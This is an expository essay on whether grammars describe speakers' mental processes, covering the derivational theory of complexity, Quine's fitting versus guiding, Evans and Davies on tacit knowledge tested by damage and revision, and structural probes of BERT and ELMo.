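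They also had some encouragement from Miller and Chomsky. In their 1963 chapter *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky had already made much the same distinction, warning that a formal description of a language is not also a model of its users. But they went on to sketch a model of the user with two components. The first has a small short-term memory and roughly analyzes the words as they come in. The second has a large long-term memory that stores a transformational grammar, and it works out the deeper structure.

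Their example was "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please". The rough analysis is the same for both sentences. The second component has to determine that others please John in the first sentence and that John pleases others in the second.

The remark that experimenters took up, about the nature, number and complexity of transformations, comes a few pages later. Hunter (2015) quotes it in full in *Sharpening the empirical claims of generative syntax through formalization*. The remark is more cautious than the research it inspired. It concerns a model of the language user, not the grammar, and it leaves open what follows if performance turns out not to depend on the transformations. The psychologists added the idea that every transformation takes a fixed amount of time.

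Still, it was a fair test of the sketch. A listener who uses a stored transformational grammar to recover deep structure has to perform some operation when she hears a passive sentence, and that operation might take time.

The same chapter contains a much more successful prediction. Miller and Chomsky assumed only that a listener has finite memory, takes in words in order and uses a phrase structure grammar. They concluded that any such listener must fail on sentences with too much self-embedding, which they measured by how many times a phrase sits inside another of the same type with words on both sides. "The pen the author the editor liked used was new", which Fodor and Garrett's students struggled with, has a degree of self-embedding of only two. Miller and Chomsky thought a phrase structure grammar was too simple for a human language, but that their conclusion would still hold with a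 better grammar. With more memory, the same listener could handle deeper embedding without any change to its grammar.

Stronger assumptions about how listeners process sentences predicted less well. If a listener always builds the largest phrases first and then their parts, long left-branching phrases, such as "John's book's cover", should overload her memory with unfinished phrases. If she always builds the smallest phrases first, right-branching sentences should overload it instead, such as "he watched the boy catch the ball that dropped from the tower near the lake". People find neither construction especially hard. Miller and Chomsky concluded that there was little to say about listeners beyond that their memory is finite and that words reach them in order.

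The prediction about self-embedding holds for any procedure a listener with limited memory might follow. But a prediction based on the number of transformations depends on which procedure listeners use, and nobody had good evidence about that.

### What Fodor, Bever and Garrett kept

Fodor and colleagues turned Chomsky's point into a precise statement about the listener's task. They described a listener as a device that takes a sentence $S_i$ and finds the structural description $SD_i$ that the grammar $G$ assigns to it:

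$$S_i \;\mapsto\; SD_i \quad \text{(the description that } G \text{ assigns to } S_i\text{)}$$

The grammar determines which description this device should output, but not what clues it may use or what operations it performs. Similarly, the definition of a square root determines that 12 is the right answer for 144, but doesn't give a method for finding it. A listener can therefore use word meanings, intonation or a good guess, as long as she reaches the right description.

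This allowed Fodor and colleagues to keep the structural descriptions, for which they saw abundant evidence in intuition and experiments, while calling the evidence for the operations "equivocal". By the same standard, they held that even if derivations had predicted difficulty perfectly, this would not have directly confirmed the grammar.

Phillips and Lewis agree that the more lasting result of this period was the support for structural descriptions, particularly surface structures. In one kind of experiment, people judged how closely the words of a sentence were related. Grouping the words by these judgments gave a good approximation to the sentence's phrase structure. In another, people heard a click during a sentence and had to say where it came. Their errors differed between "The general defied the troops to fight" and "The general desired the troops to fight". These sentences have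 the same sequence of word types, but the general defies the troops, whereas he desires that they fight.

More recent recordings of the brain's electrical activity show a response to almost any grammatical error within a few hundred milliseconds. Listeners must therefore be building a representation of the sentence that is detailed enough to reveal the error. Phillips and Lewis acknowledge that this representation need not be exactly the linguist's description, because a different system could detect the same errors.

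People don't always end up with the right structural description, either. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", they often say that Anna dressed the baby, although the grammar allows only that she dressed herself. Phillips and Lewis point out that people can build a grammatical structure that is a poor analysis of the words they read. This may be true, but it makes the claim about structural descriptions harder to test, since a wrong answer no longer automatically counts against it.

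Descriptions and operations are also hard to separate. Miller and Chomsky's structural description of "John is easy to please" included a record of the transformations that produced it. If a description includes such a record, a psychologist who accepts the description has accepted the transformations in some form, even if no listener ever carries them out.

### Three readings of a derivation

Phillips and Lewis distinguish three ways to understand a derivation. In many grammars, the derivation of "What did John eat?" starts with *what* after *eat*, as the thing eaten, and then moves it to the front.

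A literalist takes a derivation to be a sequence of mental operations that speakers can carry out, though not necessarily when they talk or listen. Evidence about timing and order is therefore relevant. In the most popular current grammars, derivations start with the most deeply embedded words, which in English usually come at the end of the sentence. People speak and understand in roughly the opposite order, and they find reading backwards difficult or impossible. A literalist can reply that the grammar is a separate system that ordinary conversation doesn't reveal. But she should be able to name some task that does reveal it, and repeated failure to find one would count against her view.

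A formalist believes that a speaker has two structures in mind, one with *what* after *eat* and one with *what* at the front, and that they are related as if the second came from the first. This does not require anything to move at a particular moment, so the view is compatible with passives taking no longer than actives. Evidence against it would be that people who understood the question showed no sign of having the first structure, for instance if nothing in their behaviour connected *what* with the position after *eat*.

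For an extensionalist, the grammar only specifies which sentences of the language are well formed, and the derivation is a convenient way of doing this. The grammar is tested by whether it allows the sentences speakers judge good and excludes those they judge bad. These judgments can mislead, since sentences like the one about calling the man up are bad for reasons unrelated to grammar. Phillips and Lewis suspect that many working linguists are comfortable with extensionalism. They object that such linguists can't also praise a derivation for its efficiency, or say that children learn the separate parts of the grammar, because on this view the parts have no mental existence of their own.

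The experiments of the 1960s are evidence against a literalist who thinks listeners run the derivation whenever they hear a sentence. They are very weak evidence against the formalist and no evidence against the extensionalist.

These readings partly correspond to the levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. The computational level specifies what a system computes, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level specifies the physical machinery. A calculator and a person with a pencil can both compute that 48 ÷ 8 = 6, but they use different steps and very different machinery. Phillips and Lewis place the extensionalist's grammar at the computational level. The literalist's derivation belongs at the algorithmic level. The formalist's claim belongs only partly at the algorithmic level, because it covers the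 representations but not the steps.

Chomsky's notion of competence claims more than a description at Marr's computational level. He described the linguist's aim as "discovering a mental reality underlying actual behavior". A computational description can be true of a system that contains nothing resembling it, just as a calculator can divide correctly without storing a definition of division. A linguist can adopt the extensionalist reading, on which a grammar describes only what the system computes. The experiments then can't refute the grammar, but the linguist has given up the claim of mental reality that made them interesting.

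Phillips and Lewis question the separation of competence from performance. They ask whether people have more than one way of assembling the same sentence. If people do, it makes sense to study what speakers know separately from how they assemble sentences, as one studies arithmetic separately from calculators. If people have only one way, the separation is only a convenience. The evidence suggests only one, though Phillips and Lewis admit that it is limited. Speaking and listening seem to proceed in the same order, and some studies found that readers who misunderstand a sentence go back to the point of error and work forwards again.

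Two other linguists, Ad Neeleman and Hans van de Koot, had argued in 2010 that the separation is real, using a thought experiment about two computers with radically different designs that both pass for native speakers. In their view, both computers speak the language, and what the computers share with people is an abstract grammar. Phillips and Lewis answered that the thought experiment shows how we use a phrase like "speaks French", not how human language works. In 2013 they could also say that no such machine existed. Language models now write fluent English, so the example is much less hypothetical, but whether these models share a grammar with their users is in dispute.

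### How a derivation could be tested

Hunter (2019), in *What sort of cognitive hypothesis is a derivational theory of grammar?*, defends a version of the formalist reading and tries to show that it has consequences. His main idea is that one can treat a procedure as a static object. "Add $x$ to $y$ and then multiply the result by $z$" is a procedure, while

$$z \times (x + y)$$

is an object that contains the same information. A derivation can likewise be a tree that shows which pieces combine with which. Hunter proposes that this whole tree, and not only the structure at the end of it, is what a speaker has in mind when she understands a sentence.

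He argues that linguists assumed this from the start. His best example is the pair about John. In the early theory, "John is easy to please" combines the structures behind "it is easy" and "someone pleases John", and a transformation moves *John* to the front in place of *it*. "John is eager to please" combines "John is eager" with "John pleases someone", and transformations delete the second *John* and the *someone*. The final structures are identical except for the adjective. If speakers had only the final structures in mind, the theory couldn't explain why they understand John's role differently in the two sentences.

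This shows that the theory needed derivations to explain what sentences mean. To show that derivations could also matter for processing, Hunter compares two small grammars that generate the same six sentences with the same final structures. One grammar has separate operations for joining two pieces (*merge*) and for taking a phrase already in the structure to a new position (*move*). The other puts each new phrase in a holding area with *insert*, then uses a single operation, *build*, both to attach a phrase for the first time and to move it later.

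Hunter turns each grammar into a probability model by giving every operation an adjustable weight, and fits both models to the same invented sample of 21 sentences. He then calculates surprisal, a measure that some researchers use to predict how hard a word is to process:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A word that was improbable given the words before it has a high surprisal. The models assign these probabilities to the two sentences that begin with *who*:

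| | *Merge* and *move* | *Insert* and *build* |
|---|---|---|
| "who will shave" | 0.148 | 0.095 |
| "who will shave themselves" | 0.042 | 0.095 |
| Surprisal at "who" | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Surprisal at "themselves" | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The two probabilities add up to 0.19 in both models, so *who* is equally surprising in each. But after "who will shave", the chance that *themselves* comes next is 0.042/0.19, or 22%, in the first model and 50% in the second. A speaker whose grammar has *merge* and *move* should therefore find *who* and *themselves* about equally hard, while one whose grammar has *insert* and *build* should find *themselves* much easier than *who*.

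Hunter also imagines a learner who meets the unknown word *foo* in "foo boys will shave" and has to decide whether it is a determiner, like *some*, or a question word, like *why*. The best *merge*-and-*move* model makes the same 26 sentences 64,900 times more probable if *foo* is a determiner than if it is a question word. The best *insert*-and-*build* model slightly favours the question word.

Hunter stresses that these are calculations about toy languages, not results about people. They also depend on his choice to attach the weights to operations. He says there is no single right way to do this, and he acknowledges that someone who regards the two grammars as notational variants could see his models as two ways of assigning probabilities to one grammar. So he has shown that derivations can affect processing, given a suitable assumption about how they do so. This answers anyone who thinks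 derivations are untestable in principle, but it gives no reason to believe in any particular derivation.

### Is competence protected from evidence?

By the early 1970s, psycholinguists were also questioning the distinction itself. Chomsky treats competence as one of several factors that interact to produce behaviour. Whether any such factor exists is an empirical question, much like whether one general intelligence underlies success at very different tasks. Speaking, listening and judging sentences might draw on partly separate abilities, and then the grammar would have no single body of knowledge to describe.

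Even if speakers have a competence separate from their performance, a grammar may not describe it. Linguists test their grammars mainly against people's intuitions about which sentences are good and which mean the same. Giving such judgments is an unusual use of language that people learn well after they can speak and understand. To decide whether a sentence is possible, someone may try to imagine a situation in which a person would say it, so memory and imagination could affect her answer just as they affect conversation. A grammar that fits the judgments perfectly might therefore be a theory of how people judge sentences. In that case, there would be little reason to expect its rules, or even its structural descriptions, to play a part in listening.

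Chomsky can reply that judgments are only evidence about competence, and that he never treated speakers' opinions about their language as infallible. This defence is reasonable, but it makes it hard to give judgments priority over other evidence. If judgments are a product of competence and other factors, so are response times and errors. By 1980 Chomsky seemed to accept this. He wrote, in a passage Hunter quotes in his 2015 lectures, that evidence about how behaviour is organised "may prove crucial to advancing the theory of underlying competence". Hunter adds that this can be true only if the theory of competence makes claims about behaviour.

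Psychologists were also suspicious because a linguist can put any awkward result down to performance. If people reject a sentence that the grammar allows, the linguist can blame their memory, and if response times don't follow the derivation, the linguist can say the listeners used a shortcut. Chomsky and the phonologist Morris Halle conceded in 1968 that where to draw the line between competence and performance was itself a hypothesis, and that some facts might turn out to belong on the other side. This was candid, but it also gave defenders of the grammar one more thing to adjust. Fortis suspects that parts of Chomsky's position are best understood as a way of protecting linguistics from psychology. He may be right, but that motive wouldn't make Chomsky's arguments wrong.

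Chomsky defends the idealisation by arguing that every science has to separate the factors that interact to produce a complex phenomenon. Physicists ignore friction when they work out how a ball rolls down a slope, without being accused of protecting mechanics from evidence. But they can also measure friction separately and calculate how far a real ball's motion will depart from the ideal.

The explanation of self-embedding comes close to this standard. Miller had argued in 1956, on other grounds, that human short-term memory is very limited. Combined with the grammar, this limit predicts which sentences people will fail to understand and that they will do better with pencil and paper. The explanations for the failures of the derivational theory were much weaker. Nobody had an independent measure of performance that predicted, before the experiment, that the passive would take time and moving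 a verb particle would not.

A claim about competence can therefore be tested only together with an explicit linking hypothesis. Hunter says in his lectures that a grammar plus a measure of complexity yields a prediction. The derivational theory of complexity was testable because it had a linking hypothesis. Phillips and Lewis argue that this hypothesis was too narrow, since so many things make a sentence hard that there was little reason to expect the number of derivational steps to be the main one.

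Hunter gives an example of how a better-supported link could help to choose between grammars. Suppose that self-embedding makes sentences hard, and that only a clause inside another clause of the same type counts. Now compare these two sentences:

- "That the food that John ordered tasted good pleased him."
- "That that the food was good pleased John surprised Mary."

If a relative clause such as "that John ordered" is the same type of phrase as other clauses, both sentences have the same degree of self-embedding and should be equally hard. If it is a different type, the sentence about Mary should be harder. It is, which supports the grammar that treats relative clauses as a different type. But someone who prefers the other grammar can keep it by rejecting the measure of complexity. To prevent this, researchers would first have to test the measure on sentences that both grammars give the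 same structure.

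## Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Hunter's two toy grammars generate the same six sentences, so speakers who had different ones in mind could talk exactly alike. The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, used a story about Danish schoolboys to raise the question of what would make one of two such grammars a speaker's own. One school teaches the boys English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and another teaches it from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike.

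Both grammars *fit* the speech of every boy, because both describe it truly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it, because guiding is a matter of cause and effect. Both grammars also fit the speech of native speakers. But Quine thinks that no grammar guides native speakers, apart from a few rules they picked up at school, because he also requires the speaker to know the rule and be able to state it.

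The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, who doesn't have to know the complicated equations that describe how she keeps her balance. For claims about what a network uses, the causal part of Quine's distinction, whether the rule helps produce the behavior, matters much more than whether the network can state the rule. A language model that can recite the rule for the English passive may still produce passives in a quite different way.

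Speakers, as Chomsky describes them, fall between the cyclist and the schoolboys. They can't state their rules, yet Chomsky holds that they have one particular set of rules rather than a rival set with the same output. Quine agrees that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, since they can produce an unlimited number of them. He questions whether they also have an unconscious preference for one set of rules.

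Quine's example is a sentence with three parts, A, B and C. One grammar divides it into AB and C, and another into A and BC. In "The chef chopped the onion", *chopped* could go with *the onion*, as in the usual analysis, or with *the chef*. Asking speakers which division is right doesn't help, because the question has no clear meaning until the linguist finds a test for it. Quine would accept a difference in how speakers are disposed to behave, such as which transformations or inferences they allow, but he wanted linguists to say what the difference was.

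Chomsky replied that this is the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. Any finite body of evidence is compatible with more than one theory, in physics as much as in linguistics. Physicists look for more evidence rather than conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true, and linguists can do the same. For example, experiments in which people misplace a click within a sentence give evidence about where the sentence's phrases begin and end.

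Chomsky is right that sentences are not the only evidence about a grammar, but Quine also wanted to know what any further evidence would show. A physicist choosing between two theories of the electron can usually say how the world would differ depending on which was true. Saying that a speaker has a rule "implicitly in mind" doesn't yet explain how that speaker differs from one who doesn't.

### A hundred sentences

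In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a difference of the right kind and illustrated it with a language small enough to describe completely. It has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means bald and *G* means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

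A theory of meaning for this language has axioms, which are the statements it starts from, and it has to yield the meaning of every sentence. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post about the debate that followed, describes three such theories:

- The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One of them is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- The rule theory has 21. Ten say what the names refer to, ten say what the predicates apply to, and the last is a rule of combination, which makes a sentence true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to.
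- The folded theory has 20. It has the same ten axioms for names, but each predicate axiom includes its own instructions for combining. The one for *F* says that a sentence made of *F* and a name is true if and only if whatever the name refers to is bald.

To find out what "Fa" means, someone using the rule theory takes the axiom for *a*, the axiom for *F* and the rule of combination, and derives that the sentence is true if and only if John is bald. Someone using the folded theory needs only the axioms for *a* and *F*. Someone using the list theory looks the sentence up. All three get the same results for all 100 sentences.

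No further sentence could distinguish the rules, because the language has no others. Most competing rules are easier to distinguish. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a network that tells cats from dogs and could be using either their ears or their pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would help to show which it uses.

Evans suggested that someone who tacitly knows a theory has a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. If she knows the rule theory, a single state is causally responsible for her understanding of all ten sentences that contain *a*, another state is responsible for the ten that contain *F*, and so on. If she knows the list theory, she has a hundred separate states, one for each sentence. On this view, a speaker tacitly knows the theory whose axioms correspond to the causes of her understanding.

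This affects which sentences people learn together and lose together. Ten sentences are enough to include every word once. After learning those ten, a learner with a separate state for each word, who could work out which part of each meaning came from the name, would understand the other ninety without having encountered them. A learner with the list theory would have to learn each of the ninety separately. Similarly, an injury that destroyed the first speaker's state for *a* would take away ten sentences at once, while the second speaker could lose any one sentence and keep the rest.

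Evans did not think that these states were beliefs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who believes that the soup contains cyanide may refuse to eat it, keep her friends away from it or serve it to her enemies. Combined with her other beliefs and desires, the belief can serve any number of projects. The state responsible for *a* is used only for understanding and producing sentences that contain *a*. The blog post concludes that this state isn't knowledge of any kind, because it has no connection with reasons or justification. That may be right, but it is a point about the word "knowledge", and Evans's proposal describes a real difference between speakers whether or not anyone calls the state knowledge.

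### Damage and revision in a toy network

The test doesn't require a speaker. Suppose a network receives one of ten names and one of ten predicates, and always chooses the matching picture out of a hundred. It could do this with a hundred separate states, one per sentence. It could have ten states for names, ten for predicates and one shared component that combines them. Or it could have ten states for names and ten circuits, one per predicate, that each combine their predicate with a name.

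Accuracy can't distinguish these three networks, because each scores 100 out of 100. Leaving some sentences out of training helps, because the network with a separate state for each sentence should then fail on those sentences, while the other two should pass. But this test shows only how a network works while it is learning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about children, who might need rules to learn a language and then stop using them, as a cyclist does with training wheels. A network might likewise start with states for words and end up with a hundred stored answers.

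A researcher can instead destroy one state of the trained network and see which sentences the network then gets wrong. Researchers do this to real networks in ablation experiments. The hundred sentences can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The list theory predicts that destroying one state makes the network get a single sentence wrong. The rule theory predicts that the network gets every sentence in a row or column wrong, or all hundred if the destroyed state is the one that combines the words. The folded theory predicts errors across a row or a column.

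A missing row is impressive evidence against the list theory. If ten separately stored sentences failed at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is

$$\frac{20}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx \frac{1}{870\ \text{billion}},$$

because only 20 of the possible sets of ten squares are complete rows or columns.

But separate states can also fail in a pattern. Martin Davies, a philosopher who developed Evans's proposal in a 1987 paper, imagined a speaker who stores the list theory in a memory of 10 × 10 cells. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to survive, one supplied row by row and the other column by column, so a blocked supply can wipe out every sentence with *a* or every sentence with *F*. The rule theory predicts the same damage, even though the speaker has a hundred separate entries and no entry for any word. Davies thinks the speaker does not have tacit knowledge of the rule theory,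 because the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells.

He therefore added a test based on revision. Suppose the speaker discovers that *a* refers to Jack, not John. If she has a single state for what *a* refers to, changing it changes her understanding of all ten sentences. The speaker with the nutrients has to rewrite ten cells, and if she corrects only "Fa", she will still think that "Ga" is about John.

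Davies also used revision to separate the rule theory from the folded theory. The rule theory has 21 axioms and the folded theory has 20, and in his subtitle he asks whether this "five per cent difference" can matter. Both theories treat names in the same way, so the revision has to concern how words combine. Suppose people start using all hundred sentences to talk about the past, so that "Fa" now means that John used to be bald. If a speaker has a single rule of combination, evidence from "Fa" alone could lead her to revise that rule and so change how she understands every sentence. If she has the folded theory, the same evidence changes only her instructions for *F*. She would reinterpret "Fb" correctly but still take "Ga" to mean that John is happy now.

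In the toy network, these predictions come to the following:

| Test | List theory | Rule theory | Folded theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentences lost when one state fails | 1 | 10, or all 100 | 10 |
| Changes needed to give *a* a new bearer | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes needed to put every sentence in the past | 100 | 1 | 10 |

Losing all hundred sentences would also distinguish the rule theory from the folded theory in principle. But it is poor evidence in practice, because enough damage will make almost any network lose everything. It is much harder to put every sentence correctly into the past by accident.

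The blog post argues that revision may not solve the problem for good, because someone might invent another arrangement, as artificial as the nutrients, in which ten separate entries always changed together. Davies would then need to explain what it takes for a causal process to depend on information, which he had not fully done. This is a fair objection to his definition, but revision is still a more demanding practical test than damage, because the entries have to change together and take on the right new meanings.

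### From the toy to a language model

Davies doubted that networks could pass his test. It requires all inputs with a given meaning to share some property that sets off the same process each time. In the networks he had in mind, a word has no fixed pattern of activity. The pattern for *coffee* in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the network might process the two in unrelated ways.

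Budding argues that language models don't need an identical pattern because they give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, which they tend to process in similar ways. This is plausible, but it makes the test less clear-cut. Similarity comes in degrees, and the difference between one cause shared by ten sentences and ten causes that happen to be very similar may also be a matter of degree.

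Budding's evidence is a kind of revision test. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered weights in GPT-J, an early language model, to replace single facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. GPT-J then usually gave the new answer when they reworded the question, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. We would expect this result if the answers to the different wordings had a common cause. If GPT-J had memorised each wording separately, the edit should have changed the answer to only one of them.

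Budding calls the evidence preliminary, with good reason. The new answers didn't always carry over to other wordings, and some unrelated answers changed. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the part where Meng's team had located the fact. Writing a new fact into a network therefore doesn't show where the old one was stored, or even that it was stored in one place.

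### The spare heart

Davies's test may also be too easy to pass. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines someone who predicts how other people's hearts will behave by experimenting on a spare heart inside her. If she wonders how fast a man's heart beats after he has climbed three flights of stairs, some unconscious mechanism puts the spare heart under the same strain, and the answer, 120 beats a minute, comes to mind.

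Each feature of the heart, such as its size or the strength of its muscle, affects a whole class of her predictions. If illness changed one feature, all the predictions it affects would change together, exactly as if she had revised an axiom in a theory of hearts. So by Davies's standard she tacitly knows such a theory, though she has only the heart itself. Heal was asking whether people understand each other through a theory of the mind or by using their own minds as a model. The example suggests that Davies's standard would leave little difference between the two.

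As one remedy, Heal considers requiring a theory to have a sentence-like form. This would exclude the heart, but it would also exclude much of what Evans and Davies wanted to include, since they never required sentences in the speaker's head. The heart is a less serious problem for someone who wants to know what a network uses, because it does produce the predictions, and its features do explain why some predictions change together. It would be a mistake, though, to infer that the heart contains statements about hearts.

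The philosopher Crispin Wright raised the related worry that the causal structure behind the hundred sentences might show only that the speaker is sensitive to the shapes of the words, and not to what they refer to. Alexander Miller replied that a theory which has to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms look like. His reply defends calling it a theory of meaning, but it doesn't show that the state for *a* has anything to do with John. Experiments on the hundred sentences alone could establish how many states there are and how they are arranged without settling what each one stands for.

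### Rules that are stated and rules that are built in

A system represents a rule if one of its states encodes the rule and another part of the system reads that state and acts on it. A system merely embodies a rule if it follows the rule because of how it is built, without any state that encodes the rule. For example, a calculator could run a stored program with an instruction to carry the one, or its circuits could carry the one without any instruction. Damage won't necessarily reveal the difference, because the calculator would fail on sums that need carrying and get the others right whether the instruction was corrupted or the carrying circuit was broken.

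Jerry Fodor, who ran the experiments on self-embedded sentences with Garrett, argued in 1968 that people represent the rules they follow, even rules they can't state. When someone ties her shoes, he suggested, it is as though a little man in her head consults a manual on tying shoes. She knows what the little man knows, even though she can't recite the manual. Fodor proposed using machine simulations as evidence of such knowledge. He argued that if the machine that best simulates a person's behaviour follows certain instructions, then the person tacitly knows those instructions, since like effects have like causes.

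But that principle is least reliable where Quine's problem arises, which is where different causes have the same effects, as in the three toy networks. Fodor could reply that the best simulation would also have to match how people learn, revise and make mistakes. A simulation that did would be a much better guide to causal structure, but it still wouldn't show that a person has a manual, because a machine with the same structure could have the procedure built into its wiring instead.

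Michael Devitt doubts that speakers represent the rules of their grammar. In 1996 he described linguistic competence as "an ability or skill", which makes it more like knowing how to swim than knowing that Paris is the capital of France. One popular argument for this view is that knowing a rule as a statement requires understanding the language it is stated in. If understanding a language consisted of knowing such statements, speakers would need to understand one language before they could understand any. The argument works well against rules written in English but less well against rules in some inner code, because a computer can carry out coded instructions without understanding them.

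Devitt's better-known argument, from his 2006 book *Ignorance of Language*, is about what a grammar describes. When biologists worked out how a honeybee's dance indicates the direction and distance of food, they had described the dance but not yet anything inside the bee. In the same way, Devitt thinks, a grammar describes the sentences that speakers produce. Speakers need some mechanism whose products obey the grammar, but it doesn't follow that the mechanism contains the grammar. Speakers may still represent the grammar, but its success is not evidence that they do, so anyone who believes they do needs evidence about processing.

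In *Psychosyntax*, Pereplyotchik (2017) looks for that evidence and defends a more limited claim. He argues that listeners build "mental phrase markers", representations of the phrase structure of the sentence they are hearing. Part of his case comes from structural priming. People who have just heard a passive sentence are more likely to use a passive to describe the next picture, even if the picture is unrelated to the sentence. Some trace of the sentence's structure seems to persist, since neither its words nor its topic carries over.

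He also draws on brain recordings, on sentences that mislead the reader, like the one about Anna and the baby, and on questions like the one about what John ate. His opponents here hold that comprehension is "brute-causal", meaning that the sounds cause understanding without any representation of syntax in between.

Priming alone doesn't refute them, because a procedure might be easier to run a second time whether or not its result is a representation. Sentences that mislead the reader are harder to explain this way. Readers who realize they misread the sentence about Anna have to give the baby a different grammatical role, which is easier to understand if they had already assigned it one.

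Pereplyotchik is closer to Devitt about the rules themselves than this disagreement suggests, because he treats the grammar as a set of embodied dispositions to carry out procedures. On this view, a listener would represent *the onion* as a noun phrase without representing the rule that a noun phrase can consist of *the* and a noun. This is roughly the position Fodor, Bever and Garrett reached when they kept the structural descriptions and gave up the operations.

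The distinction affects what a probe can find. A probe can be trained to identify noun phrases because some stretches of text are noun phrases and others are not. But a rule that a network merely embodies is in the weights, which stay the same for every sentence, so it doesn't supply a label that varies between activations. A probe can therefore detect the results of applying the rule without showing how the network arrived at them.

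The network may also follow the rule only some of the time. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) contrasts two ways to relate a network to a theory of competence. On the standard view at the time, the theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, and no knowledge of the theory inside the network explains that behaviour. The alternative, which the paper calls a "rogue" model, has two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them embodies the theory. A network for the hundred sentences could be a rogue model if it combined words by rule but had also memorised the most common sentences. Destroying its state for *a* would then remove only part of a row.

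## What a successful probe shows

To train a probe for a structure such as the noun phrase, researchers start with examples $x_i$ that linguists have annotated with labels $z_i$. They run each one through the network, record the activations $f_l(x_i)$ at some layer, and train the probe $g$ on part of the data. Then they score it on $N$ examples that they held back:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(f_l(x_i)) = z_i\,\big]$$

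Each term in the sum is 1 if the probe's guess matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

Testing a probe on held-out examples shows whether it has only memorised its training examples, but not whether its score is high. Belinkov imagines a score of 87.8 and asks what to compare it with. One option is the score from always guessing the most common label. Others are the scores of the same kind of probe trained on word vectors that ignore context, or on a network with random weights. Probes trained on random networks do better than one might expect, because the networks' activations still depend on the words in the sentence.

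### A tree made of distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees in BERT and in ELMo, another early language model. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on instead of grouping words into phrases. In "Chefs often chop onions", the other three words depend on *chop*. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Chefs* is one link from *chop* and two from *often*, even though *often* is the next word.

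Their structural probe is a matrix $B$ that turns each word's activation $h_i$ into a new vector $Bh_i$, whose entries are weighted sums of the old ones. Training adjusts $B$ until the squared distance between two new vectors is as close as possible to the tree distance $d_T$ between the two words. For a sentence $s$ with $|s|$ words, the error is

$$\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\Big|$$

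and training minimises the total over all the annotated sentences.

Suppose $B$ sends *chop* to (0, 0, 0), *chefs* to (1, 0, 0), *often* to (0, 1, 0) and *onions* to (0, 0, 1). Then every squared distance is exactly right. Now suppose $B$ maps into only two dimensions and sends *chop* to (0, 0), *chefs* to (1, 0), *often* to (0, 1) and *onions* to (−1, 0).

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance, three dimensions | Squared distance, two dimensions |
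|---|---|---|---|
| chefs – often | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| chefs – chop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| chefs – onions | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| often – chop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| often – onions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| chop – onions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In two dimensions, one pair's distance is off by 2. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so the error is 4/16, or 0.25. To turn distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connect all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. Both versions of $B$ give the correct tree, so a probe can get every link right while getting some distances wrong.

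Ordinary distances would not work even for this sentence. *Chop* would have to lie exactly halfway between *chefs* and *often*, and also between *chefs* and *onions*. That would put *often* and *onions* in the same place, when they should be 2 apart. Hewitt and Manning report only that squared distances worked better in practice. With squared distances, any tree, including an incorrect one, fits perfectly if each link has its own perpendicular direction. The test is therefore whether one $B$ gives the right trees for thousands of sentences, including new ones, rather than for a single sentence.

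On sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the probe recovered these shares of the links:

| What the tree comes from | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Joining each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after a layer with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

A second matrix, trained so that a vector's squared length matches the word's depth in the tree, gave the direction of the links. It found the word at the top of the tree in 89.4% of sentences for layer 15 of BERT-large, compared with 64.4% for the random layer. The trees also fit in a small subspace of BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional activations, since giving $B$ more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further improvement.

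### What links the distances to syntax

Psycholinguists had tried something similar by the early 1970s, by asking people to judge how closely the words of a sentence were related. Some people rated each pair of words from 1 to 7. Others took the words three at a time and marked the most and least closely related pairs, or sorted the words into piles. The experimenters told them to judge by the structure of the sentence, not by any connection in meaning between the words.

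These ratings say nothing about phrases until someone adds an assumption about how the two are connected. The psycholinguists made theirs explicit. Every phrase has a degree of cohesion, and a phrase inside another is more cohesive than the phrase around it. Two words are then as closely related as the smallest phrase that contains both is cohesive:

$$r(w_i,w_j) = c(P_{ij}), \qquad P \subset Q \;\Rightarrow\; c(P) > c(Q)$$

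Here $r$ is relatedness, $c$ is cohesion and $P_{ij}$ is the smallest phrase containing both words. The first equation is the interpretation axiom.

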